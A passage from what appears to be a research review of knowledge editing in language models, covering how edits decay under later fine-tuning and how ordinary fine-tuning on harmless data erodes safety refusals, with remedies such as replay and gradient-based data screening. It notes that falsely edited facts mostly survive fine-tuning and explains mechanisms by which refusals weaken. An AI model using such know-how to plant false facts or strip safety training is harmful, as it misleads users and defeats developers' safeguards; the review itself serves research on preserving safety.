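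Performance had already been falling for several rounds before the overall similarity between the original and edited dominant parts dropped sharply, after about the fifteenth round, so the timing does not prove that rotation caused the collapse. Stronger evidence comes from REVIVE, a method from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues that removes every component of an update that uses a dominant input or output direction. With this filter, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83.45% after 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, while ordinary MEMIT degraded rapidly. But filtering also makes each update smaller, so part of the benefit may come from slower growth.

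Liu, Gu and colleagues based a similar remedy, SPHERE, on how evenly the rows of a weight matrix are spread out in direction. When they made 5,000 edits with each of six methods, failures coincided with abrupt changes in this spread. SPHERE weakens or removes the parts of each update that lie along the main input directions of the original matrix. REVIVE also protects output directions.

SPHERE also shows that tests of general ability can miss failed edits and the loss of neighbouring facts. After 15,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 performed as well as before on four tests of reasoning and question answering. But only 52.9% of the edits still worked, though that was far more than the 4.4% with AlphaEdit alone. Locality, which measures how well neighbouring facts are preserved, had fallen from 18.1% to 5.0%.

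### Why published rankings disagree

These remedies are hard to rank because the studies count edits differently. SPHERE's 15,000 edits were made in 150 weight updates of 100 facts each, and REVIVE's 10,000 edits in 100 updates, while batch-equivalent editing updated the weights 10,000 times. Calculating an update for 100 facts together already avoids many of the conflicts that arise from handling them one by one.

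Results for the same method can also differ widely between studies. RLEdit trains a second network to produce updates. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report an 81.6% success rate for it on a Llama 3 model after the full ZsRE sequence of 19,086 edits, while Liu, Liu and colleagues report 0% on an instruction-following Llama 3 model after 6,000 ZsRE edits. Both teams made one edit per step. Their models and settings differed, but such a large gap suggests that the outcome depends heavily on implementation.

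The advantage of batch-equivalent editing over the best alternatives also varies by benchmark. After 6,000 edits to Llama 3, batch-equivalent editing had a success rate of 96.4% on CounterFact, compared with 64.6% for HSE, another method that takes earlier edits into account. On ZsRE, the rates were almost equal, at 97.7% for batch-equivalent editing and 97.8% for HSE.

### Keeping edits outside the weights

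A developer can also leave the original weights alone and store the new facts elsewhere. The system then has to recognise when a question concerns a stored fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared five such methods with a batch-equivalent form of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3:

| Method | Where the edits are | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | Examples added to the prompt | 100% | 51.2% | 21.1% |
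| SERAC | External memory, with a classifier to select it | 0% | 0% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Stored replacements for internal activity | 100% | 13.8% | 21.6% |
| WISE | A separate set of trained weights | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| MEMOIR | Additional memory weights | 78.1% | 40.2% | 21.5% |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | The original matrices | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% |

GRACE and SERAC don't change the base model, so 21.6% is probably close to the highest locality possible on this test. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored only slightly lower, and it answered far more of the reworded prompts. IKE had a 100% success rate on Llama 3 but only 61% on the much smaller GPT-2 XL, because it relies on the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. It was also the slowest method because it adds text to the prompt.

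GRACE fails on reworded questions because it replaces the model's activity only when that activity closely matches a stored key. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness when GRACE is used to teach models to name objects such as traditional musical instruments. With single edits to a Qwen3-VL model, GRACE corrected 99.5% of the original errors but scored 2.4% on reworded questions and 4.6% on other pictures of the same kind of object.

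Edits stored separately from the original weights can still interfere with one another. Nikandrou and colleagues made up to 250 edits in a row and compared the first quarter with the last. After fine-tuning the final layer of the language model, 19.2% of the earliest edits and 54.4% of the latest still worked, which is ordinary forgetting. With the original version of WISE, the figures were 29.6% and 24.8%. Even recent edits mostly failed, which suggests that the accumulated edits were interfering with one another in the same added weights. The developer can recover the original model by removing those weights, but the recovered model lacks the facts the edits were meant to add.

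## Whether edited facts survive later fine-tuning

Even a successful edit may not last, because developers often fine-tune an edited model for a new task. If fine-tuning erases the edits, developers have to repeat them for every fine-tuned version. If it doesn't, a false fact planted in a public model will spread to models that others build from it.

### How to count lost edits

The basic experiment has three steps:

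1. Edit a set of facts and check which edits work.
2. Fine-tune the edited model on data unrelated to those facts.
3. Check each edit again with the same questions.

Comparing edit success rates before and after fine-tuning gives only the net loss. *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed the edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that stop working after fine-tuning.

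Suppose a developer makes 100 edits and 90 of them work. After fine-tuning, 60 of those 90 still work, and 4 of the 10 failed edits have started to work. The success rate has fallen by 26 points, from 90% to 64%, but the model has lost 30 edits, so the flip ratio is 30/90, or 33%. (The formula printed in the paper divides by all 100 edits, which would give 30%.)

When almost every edit works before fine-tuning, few can start working afterward, so the drop in success rate should nearly match the flip ratio. The published flip ratios for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, are inconsistent with its success rates. After 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact, LoRA fine-tuning cut the success rate from 99.1% to 94.3%. At most 0.9% of the edits could have started working, so at most 5.7% could have stopped working, yet the published flip ratio is 22.4%. In another case, the success rate fell by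 66 percentage points, but the flip ratio was zero. The success rates are therefore a better guide to how many edits survived.

### What fine-tuning did to the edits

Cheng and colleagues made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. They either updated every weight or used LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. They tested more than 200 combinations. They did not fine-tune an edited DeepSeek model because too few of its edits had worked.

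LoRA fine-tuning removed most of the effect of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 7B. The success rate on ZsRE fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. The unedited model already gave 45.6% of the wanted answers, and 46.9% after LoRA fine-tuning, so more than 90% of the improvement from editing had disappeared.

Results for the other models varied widely. These are the success rates for 1,000 edits, before and after LoRA fine-tuning:

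| Model and benchmark | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 77.9% → 43.5% | 93.1% → 54.5% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 99.1% → 84.5% | 99.3% → 84.7% |
| Llama 2, ZsRE | 51.4% → 46.5% | 93.2% → 50.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 93.4% → 78.4% | 100% → 89.3% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 100% → 99.0% | 98.4% → 99.7% |
| Llama 2, CounterFact | 100% → 94.0% | 99.1% → 52.4% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's in all three models. At this number of edits, the clearest evidence is from Llama 2 on CounterFact, where both methods started near 100%. On ZsRE, MEMIT's success rate in Llama 2 had little room to fall because it was only about six points above the unedited model's before fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, more of AlphaEdit's edits than MEMIT's still worked after fine-tuning. With 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit did worse in some cases. For example, its success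 rate in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact fell from 92.9% to 53.9%, while MEMIT's fell from 79.2% to 62.1%.

Some of the published figures contain errors. In the main results, MEMIT has the same scores on CounterFact as on ZsRE for 1,000 edits to Llama 2, so the table above uses the CounterFact scores from the appendix, which are different. For AlphaEdit on GPT-J, the LoRA results for 100 and 1,000 ZsRE edits are identical on all three measures, which suggests a copying error. The large loss in Llama 2 is more reliable, since 51.5% of the edits still worked after DoRA, almost the same as after LoRA.

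Full fine-tuning barely affected many of GPT-J's edits. With 1,000 MEMIT edits on ZsRE, the success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.7%. But the edits may have survived because the training was ineffective. An unedited GPT-J averaged 37% on the new tasks after full fine-tuning, compared with 64% after LoRA.

In Llama 2, full fine-tuning seems to have damaged ordinary knowledge too. The success rate for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE fell to 24%, well below the unedited model's 46%. In an unedited copy, fine-tuning lowered the score on CounterFact's neighbouring facts from 91% to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two answers. Cheng and colleagues consider catastrophic forgetting an unlikely cause because the fine-tuned models did well on the commonsense tasks. However, they had just trained the models on those tasks, so the scores are weak evidence about older knowledge.

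A few failed edits started working after fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits on ZsRE from 77.9% to 81.2%. In one CounterFact example, the edit was meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward.

In examples they examined by hand, Cheng and colleagues noticed that lasting edits often had common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while lost ones had rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. If fine-tuning makes a model default to common words, the model will sometimes give the intended answer by chance, so an edit that starts working after fine-tuning was not necessarily stored in the weights.

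How well edits survive also depends on the fine-tuning data. Of 100 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on ZsRE, 89.9% worked after DoRA fine-tuning on commonsense questions, but only 75.6% worked after the same procedure on HotpotQA, which relies more on factual knowledge. Cheng and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the training settings for HotpotQA.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits might be fragile

AlphaEdit's edits may be unprotected during fine-tuning because they lie in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. If the fine-tuning data hardly use those directions either, damage to an edit barely raises the training loss, so training does little to correct it.

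This explains why training would not repair an edit, but not what damages it. Suppose the edit affects the output for the key $(1,0)$, while every fine-tuning example produces the key $(0,1)$. The gradient for the matrix is then zero in its first column, where the edit is stored, so plain gradient descent on that matrix would not change the edit.

LoRA can damage the edit even in this case. It adds a product $BA$ to the weights, where $A$ usually starts with random values, such as $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The fine-tuning examples change only the second value of $A$, so the 0.6 stays. Once training moves $B$ away from zero, $BA$ also changes the output for the edited key. At first, that output changes by 0.6 for every change of 0.8 in the output for the fine-tuning key.

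Full fine-tuning can damage an edited fact in other ways. If the fine-tuning keys overlap slightly with the edited direction, Adam can turn tiny but consistent gradients into large changes, as it does for words missing from the new data. Fine-tuning can also alter the key by changing earlier layers, or alter how the model uses the edited output by changing later ones.

To find out why edits are generally fragile, Cheng and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. Fine-tuning changed it more than editing did, across more layers and in nearly perpendicular directions. The average cosine similarity between the two changes was between 0.02 and 0.15 in the three models, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning may overwrite the edits. But two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close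 to perpendicular. The published averages are also not broken down by editing method, so they cannot explain a difference between AlphaEdit and MEMIT.

A better test would vary how strictly the editing method avoids the directions used by existing knowledge, while keeping the size and initial success of the edits the same. If the explanation is right, the more restricted edits should decay faster under identical fine-tuning. Researchers could also copy the edited matrices back into the fine-tuned model. If the edits then worked again, fine-tuning must have damaged them in those matrices. If they still failed, changes elsewhere in the model would be at least partly responsible.

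### Edited facts compared with pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can also erase pretrained facts, so the loss of edits does not by itself show that they are unusually fragile. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well edited and unedited facts survive fine-tuning. They edited a model to give false answers about 50 facts it had already learned and left another 100 learned facts unedited. They removed fine-tuning text that shared important words with any of these facts, to avoid teaching or contradicting them.

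The editing methods included ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. With each of these, Wen and Zhang made one edit to a fresh copy of the model, so the edits could not interfere with one another. After SFT on general instructions, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights retained the following shares of the facts:

| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
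|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The SFT erased almost a fifth of MALMEN's edits but almost none of the pretrained facts that remained after editing. The edits seem as durable as pretrained facts if only the scores after the SFT are compared. Before the SFT, however, all the edits worked, while editing had already reduced the score on pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%.

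The model's initial confidence in an edit did not predict whether the edit would last. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the average probability of the edited answers above 99%, compared with about 60% for the pretrained facts, yet fine-tuning on web text erased far more of the edited facts than of the pretrained ones. For example, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, with a probability of 99.2%. After two passes through the web text, the model's top answer was Intel, and neither Apple nor Microsoft was among its top three.

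Losing an edit therefore does not necessarily restore the original fact. In another example, Cheng and colleagues changed a model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London.

### Why pretrained facts might last longer

Pretraining usually presents a fact in many different contexts, while an editing method may use only one sentence. Wen and Zhang suggest that this variety makes pretrained facts more robust. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived fine-tuning on short factual statements, like those used for editing, better than fine-tuning on web text, film reviews or instructions. This suggests that the edits depended on the format of the text. Making the same edits with one, ten and a hundred wordings would test more directly whether variety makes a fact more robust.

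Pretrained facts may also be spread across more layers. To test this, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned five layers at a time. The model lost the most edits when those five layers were centred on layer 10, while the choice of layers made little difference to pretrained facts. In another test, they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40. The model retained edited and pretrained facts equally well, but it learned the new data more slowly.

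Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2, finding that more edits were lost when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers than when they fine-tuned all of them. This seems to be a mistake. For 1,000 edits, the scores they give for fine-tuning all layers of Llama 2 are identical to the GPT-2 XL scores in their appendix. The appendix also gives Llama 2's own scores, which change the result:

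| Layers fine-tuned with DoRA | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 61.0% | 56.9% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Unedited layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning seems to have helped a little in Llama 2. It did not help in GPT-J, where 86.4% of 100 MEMIT edits on ZsRE worked after fine-tuning with the edited layers frozen, compared with 89.9% after fine-tuning every layer. Freezing only the edited layers cannot fully protect an edit, because the edit also depends on the other layers to produce the right key and use the edited output.

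The edits in Wen and Zhang's study were false, so they may also have faded because they conflicted with related facts elsewhere in the model. But MALMEN's edits were false too and lasted much longer than ROME's, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Storing edits in only a few layers cannot fully explain the fading either, because MALMEN changed only six of Llama 3's 32 layers. To separate these causes, researchers could teach a model true facts it does not know, using edits for some and varied training text for others, and then fine-tune it.

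Neither study shows whether the lost edits were erased or only hidden. Researchers could find out by repeating the test that Zheng and colleagues used on invented biographies, this time retraining the model on half of the lost edits.

### When to edit and what to retest

The models in these two studies date from 2019 to 2025, and the largest has 8 billion weights. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited models with up to 72 billion weights, but the results on survival come from much smaller models, so the exact survival rates may not apply to current models.

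Given the size of some of the losses, a developer who controls both steps should fine-tune first and edit afterwards. Editing first can also make fine-tuning less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, fine-tuned models scored lower on the new tasks if they had been edited beforehand. But neither study tested fine-tuning before editing, so the developer would still need to check that the edits had not damaged what the model learned in fine-tuning.

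After any later fine-tuning, every edit needs to be tested again, including with reworded questions and neighbouring facts. A company that releases an edited model cannot control what users do with it, but it can publish its edits and test questions so that users can check the edits. Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove malicious edits from a downloaded model. In GPT-J, 99% of 1,000 false facts inserted with MEMIT still passed the CounterFact test after LoRA fine-tuning.

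## Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals of harmful requests

Fine-tuning can erase learned behaviours as well as facts. Developers train assistants to refuse to help with serious harm, such as violence or fraud, but later fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a model answer requests it used to refuse.

Qi and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, and likened it to catastrophic forgetting. The problem matters most to companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues point out that such a company controls the training but not the data, and is still responsible for what the resulting model does.

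### How much refusals weaken

Researchers usually send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and have another model judge the answers. They call the share of unsafe answers the attack success rate, even when nobody is attacking the model. This rate and the refusal rate may not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a useless but harmless answer.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion on everyday instructions and answers. They also tracked general knowledge with MMLU. The results in per cent were:

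| Fine-tuning | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals. After training on 10,000 refusals, neither model gave any unsafe answers, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised their rates of unsafe answers to 59.6% and 67.5%.

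The full fine-tuning, though, was so harsh that the MMLU score fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No developer would release a model that had lost so much. Still, after 100 examples, Qwen's refusals had collapsed while its MMLU score had dropped by less than 5 points, so a test of general knowledge could easily have missed the problem.

Gentler training can also weaken refusals, and how much depends on the task. Alssum and colleagues taught a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 mathematics problems and 46.4% after 10,000 coding examples, but only 6.2% after 5,000 sentences from film reviews.

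How much fine-tuning weakens refusals also depends on the model. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on 100 mathematics problems and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, the average score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for a Qwen3 model, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for a Llama 3.2 model.

Image generators have a similar problem. They don't usually refuse in words, so developers alter them to prevent harmful output such as nudity or gore. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 ways of doing this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They fine-tuned the altered models on harmless datasets of 1,000 to 50,000 images, and many of the models began producing harmful images again. Image quality improved in all 11 cases, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the problem.

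The size of these losses is hard to judge because the published robustness scores don't fit the printed formula. In that formula, a score of 0.5 means no change. The SalUn method left only 0.2% of images harmful before fine-tuning, so it could score at most 0.55, but its published scores include 0.726 and 1.000. The rankings are probably more reliable. After full fine-tuning on general images, RECE ranked first with 0.980 and FMN last with 0.149. Nine of the 11 methods did worse on average when the fine-tuning data had captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi.

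### The pull of the pretraining data

One explanation is that models get far less safety training than pretraining, so they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls this tendency "elasticity".

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. It compares a large dataset $D_1$, such as the pretraining corpus, with a small one $D_2$, such as the safety data, when the developer adds a little new data. Up to a constant factor,

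$$\frac{\text{change in fit to }D_2}{\text{change in fit to }D_1}\approx\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, further fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining corpus. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the softer one, which corresponds to the safety data, stretches further.

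The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together. Real training happens in stages, and models usually forget older data first, which would put pretraining at greater risk than safety training. The result also requires more than a difference in dataset size. If a model only counts answers and the three datasets have no answers in common, adding the third shrinks the share of every earlier answer by the same factor, so the small dataset is affected no more than the large one. Whether the small dataset is affected more depends on how the answers in each dataset are distributed, and Ji and colleagues describe their assumption about this as the theory's main limitation.

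The printed definitions also contain a sign error. The formula gives a better fit a higher score, but the text treats a higher score as worse. The error doesn't change the ratio, but it reverses the direction of the theorem if the formula is taken literally.

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each after every third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers, though the smallest gap was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. Because the two directions used different texts, the loss may have been lower only because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

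Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews.

The second stage of the rebound experiments trained the model against the behaviour it had learned in the first. The results show that a small amount of contrary data can quickly reverse a behaviour, but they do not explain why training on harmless mathematics problems should weaken refusals.

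Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned models on different parts of a harmless dataset, then measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the pretrained model and from the safety-trained one. Training on the examples with the largest gradients weakened safety most. It also left a Qwen2.5 model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for examples with medium gradients) and further from its safety-trained version (0.25, compared with 0.17). A Llama 3.1 model showed the same pattern.

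This fits elasticity, but the published comparison doesn't include the divergence between the pretrained and safety-trained models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning moved a model back towards its pretrained state or only moved it less far away. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients point from the safety-trained weights towards the pretrained ones. They found a modest tendency in the final layer and none in the middle layers.

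### A few sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals because of geometry, not the amount of data. Refusals may depend on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. A random update would almost certainly miss those directions, but they argue that training curves towards them even if it starts out perpendicular.

Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

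1. A safety behaviour depends strongly on a few directions in the weights and hardly at all on the rest, as measured by Fisher information.
2. The first fine-tuning step has almost no component along those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later steps towards them.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. If training follows the gradient continuously for a short time $t$, the weights move by about

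$$-t\,g+\tfrac12t^2Hg$$

Under the second condition, the first term adds almost nothing along the sensitive directions. Under the third, the other term does, so movement along these directions grows as $t^2$. Damage to the outputs grows with the square of the movement. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the bending, weighted by sensitivity, the damage is at least about

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\gamma t^2\right)^2=\tfrac18\gamma^2t^4$$

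Doubling the training time therefore multiplies this lower bound by 16.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that start at zero, and its refusals have a Fisher information of 100 for $\theta_1$ and 1 for $\theta_2$. If the fine-tuning loss is $-\theta_2-\theta_1\theta_2$, it slopes only along $\theta_2$ at the start, so the first step doesn't change $\theta_1$, the weight to which refusals are more sensitive. But as $\theta_2$ grows, the loss begins to slope along $\theta_1$ too. After a short time $t$, $\theta_2$ has moved by about $t$ and $\theta_1$ by about $t^2/2$.

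| Time | Damage through the sensitive weight | Damage through the other weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.00625 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The damage through the sensitive weight grows 16-fold, as the fourth-power law predicts. The total damage grows only 6.4-fold, because most of the early damage comes from the weight that hardly matters. The law describes only the damage through the sensitive weight, which may not be the largest part early in training.

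### Whether the loss is inevitable

Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is inevitable under these conditions, but their proof has a gap. It approximates the damage with the quadratic Fisher formula, whose error can be as large as a constant times $t^3$. At small $t$, this is larger than the $t^4$ term in the lower bound (ten times larger at $t=0.1$, ignoring constants). Subtracting the error can therefore make the bound negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any damage. A more careful treatment of the error might close the gap, but the published proof does not establish the bound for early training, the stage it is meant to describe.

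Any small initial overlap weakens the bound further, because the proof subtracts a term proportional to $t$ for it. An appendix covers the case where the sensitive directions rotate during training. The correction for this is proportional to $t^2$, the same power as the bending, so the result holds only if the effect of the bending exceeds the correction.

The evidence for the three conditions is also uneven. Springer and colleagues measured the first condition on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They did not measure the third, on which the whole mechanism depends, because calculating it for a language model takes too much computation. The theory does not show that harmless tasks usually meet this third condition.

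They tested whether a model's total weight change, weighted by Fisher information, was related to how harmful its answers were. With full fine-tuning, this score separated most of the risky datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it uses the weight changes of a model that has already been fine-tuned. It also cannot show whether those changes came from curvature or from overlap at the first step.

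In some of the paper's own experiments, fine-tuning did not increase harmfulness. The Llama 3.2 model's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics. The theory also covers only training on the new task alone. Adding safety examples changes the loss, and therefore the direction in which the training path curves.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. They measured how far the weights moved in the direction from the original model's weights to those of a copy trained on harmful answers. Most of this movement happened early, when a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 later, after the movement had slowed.

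This delay fits a fourth-power law, but it also fits a simple threshold beyond which refusals fail. Part of the movement may have little to do with safety. The researchers used SFT for both the harmful copy and the harmless fine-tuning, so the two may share changes that come from learning to imitate example answers.

### What happens without conflicting examples

A simpler theory blames a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety training. If it were right, removing those examples should protect refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking examples with two published methods and training Llama 3.1 on the 100 that conflicted least. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in per cent:

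| Model before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but the models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals without conflict, although conflict makes the loss worse.

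These results fit Springer and colleagues' theory that a harmless-looking first step offers no lasting protection. But they don't confirm that curvature is the cause, because the least conflicting examples in a dataset can still conflict somewhat, and the training was harsh enough to damage general knowledge too. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues that attributes much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings. Their own LoRA results give this some support, since the released models gave no more unsafe answers after training on 100 examples than before. But in the Llama models with extra safety training, unsafe answers rose from zero to 24.5% in the model trained on 256 safety examples and to 11.0% in the one trained on 10,000.

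### Refusals that remain in the model

Guo and colleagues propose that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that the connection between recognition and refusal has weakened near the output. The best evidence is that refusals are easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

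Starting the model's answer with an apology also restored some refusals, without any training. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256. This is weaker evidence, because an apology makes a refusal the natural continuation even for a model with little safety training.

The internal measurements are harder to interpret. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model calculates its next word directly from that activity, so copying it would transfer almost any difference between two models.

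They also found that the refusals' sensitivity to weight changes rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They calculated this from fixed refusal texts, not the model's own outputs. The gradients for a fixed text tend to grow when the model gives that text a lower probability, so the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

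The quick recovery resembles the biography experiments by Zheng and colleagues, in which brief retraining revived facts that seemed lost. It suggests that a developer can often repair refusals with little retraining. But the general tests that Guo and colleagues repeated after the repair, such as MMLU, do not measure whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

### Replaying safety examples

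Alssum and colleagues compared several methods for protecting refusals during fine-tuning. Some replay safety examples, in an amount equal to 5% of the new data. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the safe model's output scores for those examples and penalises any departure from them. A-GEM uses the examples to calculate a safety gradient, and removes the part of each update that would conflict with it. Learning without forgetting needs no old examples, and instead keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before. The results for Llama 2 in per cent were:

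| Method | Unsafe answers after mathematics | Mathematics accuracy | Unsafe answers after coding | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Merging weights afterwards | 16.0 | 22.8 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

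Replay almost eliminated unsafe answers with little loss of accuracy on the new task. DER lost 2.8 points on the 500-problem mathematics test, a difference of 14 problems that could be due to chance. Elastic weight consolidation barely protected refusals during the mathematics training, and it more than halved coding accuracy.

The methods differ more when some of the customer's data are harmful. With 10% harmful examples among the mathematics problems, the share of unsafe answers rose to 16.6% with A-GEM but only 2.3% with DER. A-GEM depends on removing the conflict from an update without losing much of the update, which isn't possible when an example teaches the opposite of a refusal.

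DER's main drawback is that it makes the model too cautious. In the runs with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues did not report this rate for runs with entirely harmless data, where it could be different.

Learning without forgetting appears to avoid the problem, with 3.0% of such requests refused. But its published rates of unsafe answers are identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. With 20% harmful data, its rate rose to 55.6%.

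### Screening the training data

A developer can also leave out the examples most likely to weaken refusals. Bach and colleagues calculate the gradient for each example in a batch and keep the 20% whose gradients are closest to the median size. Unlike ranking by conflict, this method uses only the gradient's size, not its direction. In their data, the examples with large gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, which differ sharply from a chat model's usual style.

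They trained three models with LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The average shares of unsafe answers across the four stages were:

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

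Training on a random fifth of the examples shows that using less data explains only part of the benefit. Average performance on the new tasks was about the same as with all the examples, or better. The method needs no safety data but takes 51% more computation. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Other simple remedies did little. Limiting the size of each update reduced the Qwen2.5 model's rate only to 31.2%, and a KL penalty for diverging from the safety-trained model only to 33.5%. O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks perpendicular, reduced it to 16.5%, but the model's average task performance fell from 59.1% to 55.7%.

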